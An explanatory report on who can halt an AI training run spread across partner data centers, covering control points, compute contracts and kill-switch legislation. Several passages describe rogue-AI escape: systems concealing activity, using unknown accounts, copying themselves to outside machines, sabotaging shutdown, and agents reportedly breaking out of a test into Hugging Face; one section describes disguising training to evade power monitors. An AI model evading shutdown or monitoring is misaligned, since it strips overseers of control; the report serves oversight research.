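# Who can physically stop an AI training run spread across partner-owned data centers in several countries

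## How a training run comes to depend on other companies' data centers

A training run is the long computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model responds. The largest models have trillions of them. The computation runs on specialized chips in data centers. *AI data centers*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, describes these buildings as warehouses that use as much power as small cities. When the run ends, its developer (the company that trains the model and writes the training software) can offer the model to users. Running the model to answer their requests, which engineers call inference, is a separate job and may happen on other machines.

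Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly train on their own chips, but cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A job's host is the company that owns or operates the data center where the job runs. Some hosts are hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others, such as CoreWeave, specialize in renting out AI chips. With one host, at least two companies can end a run: the developer and the host. With several hosts in several countries, each company and government has only part of that ability. As of December 2026, there is no public case of anyone forcing a multi-site run to stop, so evidence about who could do it has to come from contracts, engineering measurements and similar incidents.

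### Steps, failures and checkpoints

In each step of training, the chips process a large batch of text and calculate how to adjust every parameter so that the model predicts that text slightly better. The full set of adjustments is called the gradient. The chips then add up their separate results and apply the sum, and the next step starts from the updated model. Epoch AI's October 2025 essay *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible future run that would take about 1.8 million steps in 100 days.

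No single chip could do all the computation needed to train a large model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta train models with 70 to 900 billion active parameters on trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), using about 100,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. Each chip processes part of the text and holds part of the model, and none can start the next step until it has the others' results. Engineers call this synchronous training. Because the chips work in step, they can also pause together, and a large cluster's power draw can then fall by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power draw of training.

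Synchronous training is easily interrupted. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 of those minutes to recover, so it does useful work only 44% of the time. They divide the machines into groups of several thousand chips, each of which can process its own share of the data. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the others keep training, which raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. Training that continues when some machines or sites drop out is called elastic training.

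Removing any part of a synchronous run halts all of it, but the halt can be brief because engineers have spent years making runs recover from failures. Meta counted 678 unexpected interruptions on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, and the job still spent 95 to 97% of its time training. Automation found and removed many of the faulty servers. A technician who unplugs one rack causes a kind of failure that the software already handles.

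A stopped run can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the training state. A clean stop saves a final checkpoint and then releases the machines in order. A hard stop kills the processes or cuts the power, and loses the work done since the last checkpoint. Neither destroys the earlier checkpoints. Ending a run for good therefore requires keeping anyone who holds a checkpoint from getting enough chips to continue, which is much harder than halting it. The lost time matters little by itself because frontier runs are long. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months, about the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027.

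### Why the chips sit in several places

Electricity is the most commonly cited reason. Builders can take an AI data center from empty land to operation in under two years, but a US grid connection of 200 megawatts or more takes over 55 months, according to Epoch AI's essay on decentralized training. Some companies avoid this wait with on-site batteries, generators or turbines that can run the data center without the grid. The first stages of xAI's Colossus in Memphis used hundreds of megawatts of on-site power. Other companies look for several smaller sites, each near a power plant with spare capacity.

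The essay uses the example of a 10-gigawatt run at 23 US locations, linked by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to cover that distance, and each exchange of gradients takes about a quarter of a second, compared with five seconds of computing. The run would take at most 5% longer than on a single campus, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the construction bill. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus where they can get the power, because every link is another thing that can break. But a limit on training time would also push companies toward multiple sites. If runs cannot get much longer than nine months, further growth has to come from more chips, either in faster-growing clusters or in more clusters.

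Chip supply is another reason for this dependence. Anthropic uses Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and rents much of this capacity from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners partly because utilities fear a young company will default on a long power contract. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company has committed at least $542 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion.

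None of this shows that a single run spans several hosts. Forlini describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that Anthropic uses to assign jobs to different chips in different clouds, but those jobs may include many separate runs and a great deal of inference. Public examples of one run on several sites are more limited. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to link distant regions of its own cloud. A run across rival hosts and national borders would go further than these, and is technically plausible but so far undocumented.

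### The parties between a developer and a chip

The number of companies involved in a training run grows quickly as you move from the developer down through its suppliers. The developer writes the software and holds the passwords to its own accounts. The cloud provider gives it machines through a control plane, the software the provider uses to start and stop machines and grant access to them.

The provider may not own the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter and so a weaker source than the prospectus, mentions a reported debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Another company may own the building and employ its staff. Even for the data centers it calls its own, under a plan named Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease capacity from partners that will secure the land and power and manage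 the sites. The electricity supplier is usually a utility, but sometimes it is the operator of turbines on the same plot. Each of these parties answers to the government of the country or countries where it does business.

Even a developer may not control the machines it pays for. Epoch AI notes that when Amazon or Microsoft runs a developer's finished model for its own cloud customers, the developer may lack operational control over those machines and be unable to move them to other work.

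### Six places to stop a run

Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many machines and have no single off switch, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observes. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 piece by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, describes intervention levels, from the hardware up to the software and communications that let a system act. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown, who need not be the developer or the owner of the technology. The available actions at each level range from narrow to broad. At the infrastructure level, for example, they range from shutting down one chip to shutting down an entire data center. For a training run on rented machines, six control points matter most.

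| Control point | Who holds it | How precise a stop | What else it takes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Developer | One run, at every site, with a final checkpoint | Nothing |
| Job scheduler, which assigns machines to jobs | Developer, if it rents whole machines; otherwise the host | One job, normally at one site | Little; other jobs can use the freed machines |
| Cloud control plane | Cloud provider | Chosen machines or a whole customer account, in that provider's data centers only | Possibly the customer's other work, including models in public use |
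| Facility operator | Host, or a local partner that staffs the building | One rack up to the whole building | Anything on the same racks or circuits, including other customers' work |
| Network | Fiber owners and carriers; the host at its own end | One link, or every link to a site | Other traffic on the link; the chips themselves stay on |
| Grid | Utility or grid operator | The whole site | Everything there that lacks on-site power |

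The upper rows are precise because training software already has pauses built in. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes schedulers that pause lower-priority jobs or shrink their share of machines, and jobs that resume later from saved states. The boundary between the second and third rows is less firm than it looks in the table. In the simplest form of recovery that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the system returns every GPU to Meta's private cloud and then requests them again, which can take five minutes. Meta both makes and receives that request. On rented machines, another company receives it and can stop a run by not granting the machines again.

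*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against putting AI chips in the same data center as other important computing, because unplugging the building would shut down both. Grid operators have the least precise control, since they cannot direct what happens inside an AI data center. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) calls such direct control practically impossible because data center operators guard their data and commercial secrets.

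A CSET paper recommends the least disruptive action that works, which is sensible advice for a misbehaving program on a known server. In a training run on 100,000 chips, small physical interventions are precise but don't stop the run, because the software routes around them. The precise actions that do work are taken through software, and the developer controls most of them.

A second way of ordering the same points comes from Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It sets out a ladder of six rungs for dealing with an AI system that has escaped its operators' control:

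1. The developer or the deployer (the company that puts the model to use) detects the problem. This fails if the system conceals its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials. This fails if the system has accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies already run on machines outside its control.
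4. The data center operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Authorities compel carriers, internet exchanges and data center landlords to cut the system off. Any path they miss is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may find computers abroad.

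The paper places cutting electricity last because it is the least precise and costliest option. It also expresses doubt that US officials could lawfully do so quickly.

The paper covers finished models in use at American sites, and the ladder changes when the target is a training run. Serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the paper notes that the sites that could serve one are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. Moving a half-trained model to a few spare servers achieves little, because continuing to train it at any speed requires another cluster of similar size. Rung five also looks easier, because an escaped agent needs only one open path to the internet, whereas sites that train together need dedicated fiber. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection could transmit gradients in under a second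 only for models of up to 560 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's largest. A site whose few dedicated links are cut can no longer take part in a synchronous run. Rung six is just as difficult as before, because backup generators can keep the chips running in either case.

The human obstacles also apply to training runs. Colgan and colleagues write that one reason the upper rungs might fail is that the developer is unwilling to act. That obstacle probably matters most here, because the developer has the most precise control.

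### Ordering a stop, carrying it out, confirming it

Legal authority to stop a training run is the right, under a contract or a law, to order the stop. Physical control is the ability to carry it out, through access to the passwords, the breakers, the building and the staff. A government may have the authority but no physical control, while a night-shift technician may be able to stop the run without having the right to order it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, on how easy it can be to shut down a single site: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks doing the same on a global scale is almost impossible, and adds that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build.

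The question of who can confirm that a run has stopped gets less attention, though CSET includes it among the questions to settle before anyone issues an order. The host could confirm it, but others would have to take its word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests two methods that require less trust in the host. An outside party could monitor a data center's power draw, provided it also knows what on-site generation the data center has, or could use cameras to check that particular chips are unplugged.

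A fall in power draw is not enough to show that training has stopped, because ordinary training produces sudden drops many times an hour. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the repeating power pattern of training steps instead. Each step has a high-power computing phase and a low-power communication phase, and the method tracks this cycle as its timing drifts, using readings from a meter that the operator does not control. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise in the paper hid training in up to 73% of such recordings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training took roughly two to four times as much computing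 to reach the same result.

These numbers are good, but a major limitation is that none of the data came from a real data center. The simulation also assumes that each step takes between about 0.7 and 2 seconds, whereas normal steps in Meta's runs at around 100,000 GPUs took about 20 seconds. Each step may contain faster cycles that a meter could detect, but someone would have to check. If a meter stops detecting training, that shows only that one site has stopped.

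### A hypothetical run on four sites

In a hypothetical run, an American developer trains one model at four sites, each with a quarter of the chips. Most parts of this run have precedents.

- Site A belongs to a hyperscaler in Virginia. It draws power from the grid and has generators for emergencies.
- Site B belongs to a specialist host in Texas, which runs it on its own gas turbines.
- Site C belongs to a rival developer, which leases it out. This sounds stranger than it is: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX, whose own AI division competes at the frontier, now rents data center capacity to both Anthropic and Google.
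- Site D is in a Gulf state, where a local partner runs the building.

Site D is the hardest to include in a synchronous run. Epoch AI's hypothetical network carries 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, carries a thirtieth of that. With 2 trillion parameters and everything else unchanged, the link would still need about 170 terabits per second, most of MAREA's capacity. Slower training steps would reduce the bandwidth needed, and a distant site could more easily do work that requires less communication, such as generating synthetic data. This report still assumes the developer has a fast enough link, because that is the case in which the most parties have some control over the run.

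Only the developer can access the run at all four sites from one place, while each host can access only the quarter at its own site. The Virginia utility can cut grid power to Site A, but that site also has generators, and Site B has no utility supply to cut. An American court or agency can issue orders directly to the developer and the three hosts in the United States, but the people who can open the breakers at Site D, in the Gulf, work for a company under another government. Confirming a shutdown also requires permission to install a meter at each site, including Site D.

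If the developer refuses to stop and the rival at Site C switches off its quarter of the chips, a synchronous run stalls at the other three sites within a step. The developer then reloads the last checkpoint and, if its software can redistribute the work, continues on the remaining chips. The rest of the run takes about a third longer than planned, or twice as long if Site A also drops out. To end the run without the developer's help, all four hosts would have to act, or enough of them that the developer no longer thinks it worth continuing.

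## What compute contracts say about suspension and termination

Each host in the hypothetical four-site run can stop its own quarter of the machines, but whether it is allowed to depends first on its contract with the developer. Companies keep most of these contracts private and publish only fragments, usually because securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their largest obligations. SpaceX and Anthropic both filed to list their shares in 2026, and each described the agreement between them, so it is probably the best-documented compute deal between a host and a frontier developer.

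### The clauses that matter in an emergency

| Clause | What it permits | How fast | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The host blocks the customer's access, for reasons the contract lists, and may restore it later | At once, or after a warning | The contract continues, and often the bill does too |
| Termination for cause | One side ends the contract because the other broke it | Usually after a period to repair the breach | The two sides may disagree about whether there was a breach |
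| Termination for convenience | One side ends the contract for any reason | After a notice period, commonly 30 to 90 days | The customer can train until the last day |
| Pay whether used ("take-or-pay") | The host collects a minimum fee even if the machines sit idle | Stops nothing | Makes a voluntary stop expensive |
| Landlord's right of entry | The building's owner goes in, normally after notice, at once in a fire or similar emergency | Minutes to days | Being in the room gives no right to switch off a tenant's machines |
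| Instructions to on-site staff ("remote hands") | The customer has the building's technicians reboot or unplug its equipment | Minutes to hours | Normally covers only the customer's own equipment |

None of these clauses obliges a host to stop anything. A government or another host cannot invoke them either, because neither signed the contract.

The right of entry matters where one company owns the building and another runs the machines, as at the leased sites Anthropic plans under Anthropic Direct. Remote hands is the closest thing a developer has to its own breaker, because a developer that lost access to its software could phone the building and ask a technician to pull the power. A developer that rents cloud machines normally has no such right, because the host owns the machines, so it has to rely on software.

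### How the Anthropic–SpaceX terms changed

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It gave no price, duration or exit terms. Two weeks later, SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The total in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) covers the full three years.

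Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then described a much shorter commitment. According to Reuters, he wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing out Colossus for years, and that the deal was a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and would offer a "reasonable off-ramp", but might need the computing power back if supply got very tight. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* pointed out that the prospectus included the 90-day notice but no six-month base term.

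SpaceX amended the prospectus the following Monday. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported the new wording, which lets either party give notice only after an initial three months. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, has the same sentence and puts the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and the newer Colossus II. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk's figure fits the amended filing if he meant the shortest possible total. If he meant 180 days before either party can give notice, the shortest total would be nine months, which no filing from that time supports.

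By October the terms had changed again. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter comparing the two companies' filings, quotes the new clause from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Neither party can cancel until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either can cancel on 90 days' written notice.

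| Filing | Monthly fee | First chance to give notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 20 | $1.25 billion | Any time | Mid-August 2026 |
| SpaceX, early June | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October 26 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | January and March 2027 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The last row assumes that the initial periods end at the start of those months. If the periods last until the end of those months, each exit comes about a month later.

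In early December 2026, neither company can give notice yet, although both seem content to part. According to 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Anthropic executives told analysts that the deal will not continue past the middle of 2027, and Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take all the computing power back. The two could agree to end the deal sooner, but either company acting alone has to wait until spring.

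A notice period gives the customer time to move its work and the host time to find another tenant, and the host keeps supplying the machines until the period ends. Epoch AI's example run takes 100 days, so a host that gave 90 days' notice on the first morning would get its machines back with ten days of training left. In a nine-month run, 90 days is a third of the schedule. Because the developer is warned at the start of those 90 days, it has enough time to finish a phase of training or copy the checkpoints to another host.

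### The right to reclaim the compute

In a reply on X at the time of the announcement, Musk also claimed that SpaceX has the right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not mention this right and that nobody outside the deal could tell whether the contract contains it. That is still the case. If there is such a clause, nobody has published what counts as harm, who decides, how much warning Anthropic gets, or whether SpaceX must show any evidence first.

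SpaceX told investors that the structure of the deal lets it reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needs to. This is the closest the filings come to a power to reclaim the machines because of what a model does, but it is a commercial power. The statement comes shortly after the termination terms, which suggests that SpaceX would reallocate the capacity by giving 90 days' notice. A power based on the model's behavior would need a separate clause, probably a ground for suspension.

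The contract would show whether either party can leave faster than the publicly disclosed 90 days' notice allows, but SpaceX has not filed it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX on May 29 whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements as exhibits. SpaceX replied on June 1 that the rules did not require it, because its business did not substantially depend on the agreements. It said it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, given the shortage, or use it for its own models, and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

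SpaceX owns and operates both Colossus sites, so its staff could cut Anthropic off at any time, whatever the contract allowed. The contract would determine only what SpaceX owed afterwards. At Colossus 1, staff could shut off the whole building without disturbing another tenant, because Anthropic took all of its capacity. Cutting off Anthropic would be harder at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model when it filed the prospectus. SpaceX would have to pick out Anthropic's machines or stop its own run as well.

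SpaceX has financial reasons both to keep the deal and to end it. In the third quarter, one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer is Anthropic. Losing that revenue overnight would hurt SpaceX, but the loss would be short if it is right that it could quickly find another tenant. A rival developer may also value the chips for its own models. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg in May that there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years. His remaining doubt was about Musk, who "can change his mind".

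Few people would decide whether to stop a run. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of its votes after the share sale. At Anthropic, the board of directors could order a run stopped. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The trustees could therefore seek a stop through the directors they elect, but this would take at least a board meeting, and possibly a change of directors first.

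The case is limited evidence about a multi-site training run because both sites are in Memphis, under one government and one operator. Also, the first use Anthropic announced for the new capacity was raising usage limits for its paying customers, which is inference rather than training. If part of a training run were there, reclaiming the machines would not give SpaceX any right to the checkpoints stored on them, because the customer keeps ownership of its models and data, according to SpaceX's prospectus.

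### The same exit in other SpaceX deals

SpaceX seems to use the 90-day exit as a standard term. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, rents capacity in Colossus 2, and Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either company can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. This deal is more relevant here than the Anthropic one because it is explicitly for training.

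Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 through June 2029, and could terminate if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google had to allow a month's grace, after which it could either terminate or take fewer chips for a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. From 2027, Google can also leave on 90 days' notice, according to the filing cited in Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

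The right to end a contract over late delivery protects the customer. In an emergency, it would work against a host that wanted to stop a run. A host that withholds machines without a contractual ground has stopped delivering, so the customer could stop paying and perhaps claim damages.

### Stopping a job without stopping the rent

A developer can stop its own training run without a contract clause or the host's agreement. Its engineers routinely end jobs through their own software. But ending a job does not return the machines to the host, so the developer still owes the fee for them.

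Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its three largest cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is due at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion. The money becomes due only as each provider hands over capacity, so Anthropic still pays if it leaves delivered chips idle, but probably doesn't pay if the provider withdraws them for reasons of its own.

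Under the SpaceX terms, if Anthropic had stopped every job at both Colossus sites at the start of December and then given notice on the first permitted day, both agreements would still have run until at least early April. Four months at the full rate comes to about $12 billion, and the total would be higher because the second agreement runs longer.

Contract clauses that charge a developer for chips whether or not it uses them do little to discourage stopping a single run that has gone wrong, but they strongly discourage a general pause in training. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and $2.4 billion to serve existing ones. A company in that position can halt one run without wasting much money, because other experiments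 can use the machines. If it halted all training, serving would have to grow about fivefold to use the same capacity, so most of the rent would be wasted.

Anthropic has few ways out of these commitments. Its amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of commitments of every kind, including leases that have not started, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). About $213.8 billion (24%) can be terminated or depends on conditions the other side has not yet met. The SpaceX agreements are the only ones Anthropic names that either party can end on 90 days' notice. The disclosed conditions concern construction and finance. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, no longer applies if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

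SpaceX can drop a computing customer in 90 days, but it has less freedom when it is the customer. It disclosed in its *S-1/A#1* that it rents computing from cloud providers under multi-year commitments that it cannot cancel and must pay for regardless of usage. It also warned investors that losing such a provider could mean interruptions, significant delays and the expense of rebuilding its products for another one.

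### The standard terms of the large clouds

Ordinary hyperscaler customers accept the provider's published terms. In 2025, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let the provider suspend a customer immediately, but on different grounds.

Amazon had the broadest right to suspend service. Its AWS Customer Agreement allowed it to suspend an account immediately upon notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to Amazon's services or any third party, could expose Amazon or others to liability, or breached the agreement. Google's cloud terms gave a customer 24 hours after a warning to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy. Google could skip the warning if it reasonably believed that the use could harm its services or other customers, or that the law required an immediate suspension. In its Online Subscription Agreement, Microsoft promised to give notice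 unless it reasonably believed it had to suspend immediately, and to suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service.

The terms on stored data matter almost as much for a training run, because the checkpoints may be in the account that the provider has just closed. Amazon agreed not to delete a customer's content for 30 days after termination, unless Amazon had terminated for cause. Microsoft could end the subscription and delete the data if the customer had not dealt with the problem within 60 days of a suspension. A developer that kept its only checkpoints with one host could lose the run this way, so serious developers probably keep copies elsewhere.

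The liability terms favored the provider. All three providers capped what they would owe at roughly the customer's previous twelve months of payments, and Amazon's customers still owed fees while suspended. In a negotiated deal, liability would likely favor the customer if the host simply stopped delivering. Amazon and Google could also each end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice.

None of these grounds explicitly covers capabilities that a model might develop during training. Amazon's reference to risks to "any third party" is probably broad enough to include a credible danger, but Google would more likely have to point to a breach of its policy or a legal requirement. Providers have used such powers to cut customers off, but a customer that spends billions negotiates its own contract and has good reason to narrow these powers. Its contract may require weeks of discussion before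 a suspension, even if the provider can close a small account within an hour. The companies often revise their published terms, so the wording may have changed.

### OpenAI's deals and the Stargate sites

Public information about OpenAI's contracts mostly concerns their size. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services and agreed to a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon. Neither announcement gave terms for suspension. CoreWeave, which also rents chips to OpenAI, said in its March 2025 prospectus that its customers generally sign take-or-pay contracts.

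It is sometimes clearer who operates a site than what the contract allows. At Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate building program, Crusoe developed the campus, and Oracle leases it and supplies the computing to OpenAI as a cloud service. OpenAI can end its own jobs there, and Oracle can close the account or release the machines. Unless the three companies have a separate arrangement, OpenAI would have to go through Oracle to get the power cut, because its contract with Oracle gives it no authority over the landlord's staff. Each extra company in the chain adds another party that can stop the machines, but also another step in passing on a request to stop them.

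Even a well-drafted right to suspend service may fail in practice. To suspend one developer at a shared site, the host's staff need to know which machines run its jobs, who may give the order outside working hours, and how to check that the order is genuine. The terms that SpaceX and Anthropic have disclosed cover fees, dates and notice, but not whether anyone has rehearsed a suspension. A company could hold the right for years without finding out that its staff can't use it.

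A run across four hosts would involve four separate contracts, each with its own notice periods and grounds for suspension or termination. If the host in Virginia suspended the developer for breaching its acceptable use policy, the host in Texas would have to keep its machines available while the run resumed without Virginia, unless its own contract also gave it a ground to suspend.

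## What laws and bills let governments order

A host that cuts off a developer on its own initiative risks a lawsuit over the contract. A lawful government order would give the host a defense and could also force an unwilling developer to stop. But as of December 2026, no US statute explicitly authorizes an official to halt a training run. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully settles how to coordinate a stop, what the company must preserve or when the system may run again. US state laws require companies to report, assess and disclose. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI does not specify who may order a halt, and disclaims any authority to license the development of new models.

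Four texts come closest, and they differ most in whom they bind.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it can stop | How fast | A model still in training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (US) | Companies that sell access to a costly model | Use of the model, user accounts, the whole system | At once; asking for reconsideration does not pause it | Arguable, and only if the company already sells another model | In a House committee |
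| SB 1047 (California) | Developers, and operators of very large clusters | Training and use | "Promptly", but only a court could compel it | Yes, explicitly | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Act (EU) | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | Availability in the EU | Probably months | No | In force; enforcement powers over these models since August 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Data center operators, among others | Whatever a national security direction specifies | As the direction sets | Possibly, through the building | Introduced in November 2025 |

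### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office posted a version of the text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days earlier. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it.

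After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to use any of these abilities or take another proportionate step. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (its parameters) and its logs, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would have to check the company's compliance through an audit, remote data or an inspection.

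The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the request fails if DHS doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force throughout, so a mistaken stop could last a week before anyone had to review it. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

If a training run were stopped, the duty to preserve the weights would leave the developer with everything it needs to resume. The bill has no rule about when the developer may resume.

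### Whether it reaches an unfinished model

The bill does not contain the word "training", so whether it covers a training run depends on its definitions. The first, "covered technology", means any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. An unfinished model can meet this test. At the rate Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX, a run on 100,000 GPUs would pass $100 million in about eight days.

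The second definition, "covered entity", is narrower. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model in training has no outside users or revenue. Even a released model can miss the revenue threshold for most of a year. For example, a model that goes on sale in February 2027 has no 2026 revenue, so it can't meet the threshold in 2027.

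OpenAI or Anthropic would probably be covered anyway because of an older model. Some of the wording suggests that the government's powers would then extend to everything the company is building. The required abilities apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean any of its models, and the listed incidents can involve any covered technology. The measures DHS must consider also include cutting the computing power allocated to a system, which would slow a training run.

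A developer could still make a decent argument in court that Congress meant the bill to cover only deployed products. The bill's heading refers to "deployment corrections", and Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes its target as incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". A new company with a lot of money and nothing on sale would be outside the bill, but DHS might be able to close this gap by rule, because it would have to revisit the bill's definitions within 90 days and then every year.

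There is also a limit on timing, which matters more for training than for a finished product. DHS can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
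- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

If a developer's tests midway through a run showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, DHS could not order the run to stop, because that finding is not on the list. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said in the press release that the bill lets the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the bill's text, that phrase appears only in the guidance on what DHS should consider when it writes the rules.

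The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before its introduction, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken out of an internal security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office says the bill addresses this, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the model was unreleased and the breach began inside a test, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

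That objection is strong but probably not decisive. In the posted text, the condition about offering to third parties applies to the company, and OpenAI sells other models. The bill's definition of red-teaming also requires a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But it would have to make that argument during an emergency, and Congress could still rewrite the clause.

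### Who receives the order, and what refusing costs

An order under the bill goes to the company that operates and sells the system. In the hypothetical four-site run, one order to one American company would be enough to cover all four sites, even Site D in the Gulf, if the company obeyed.

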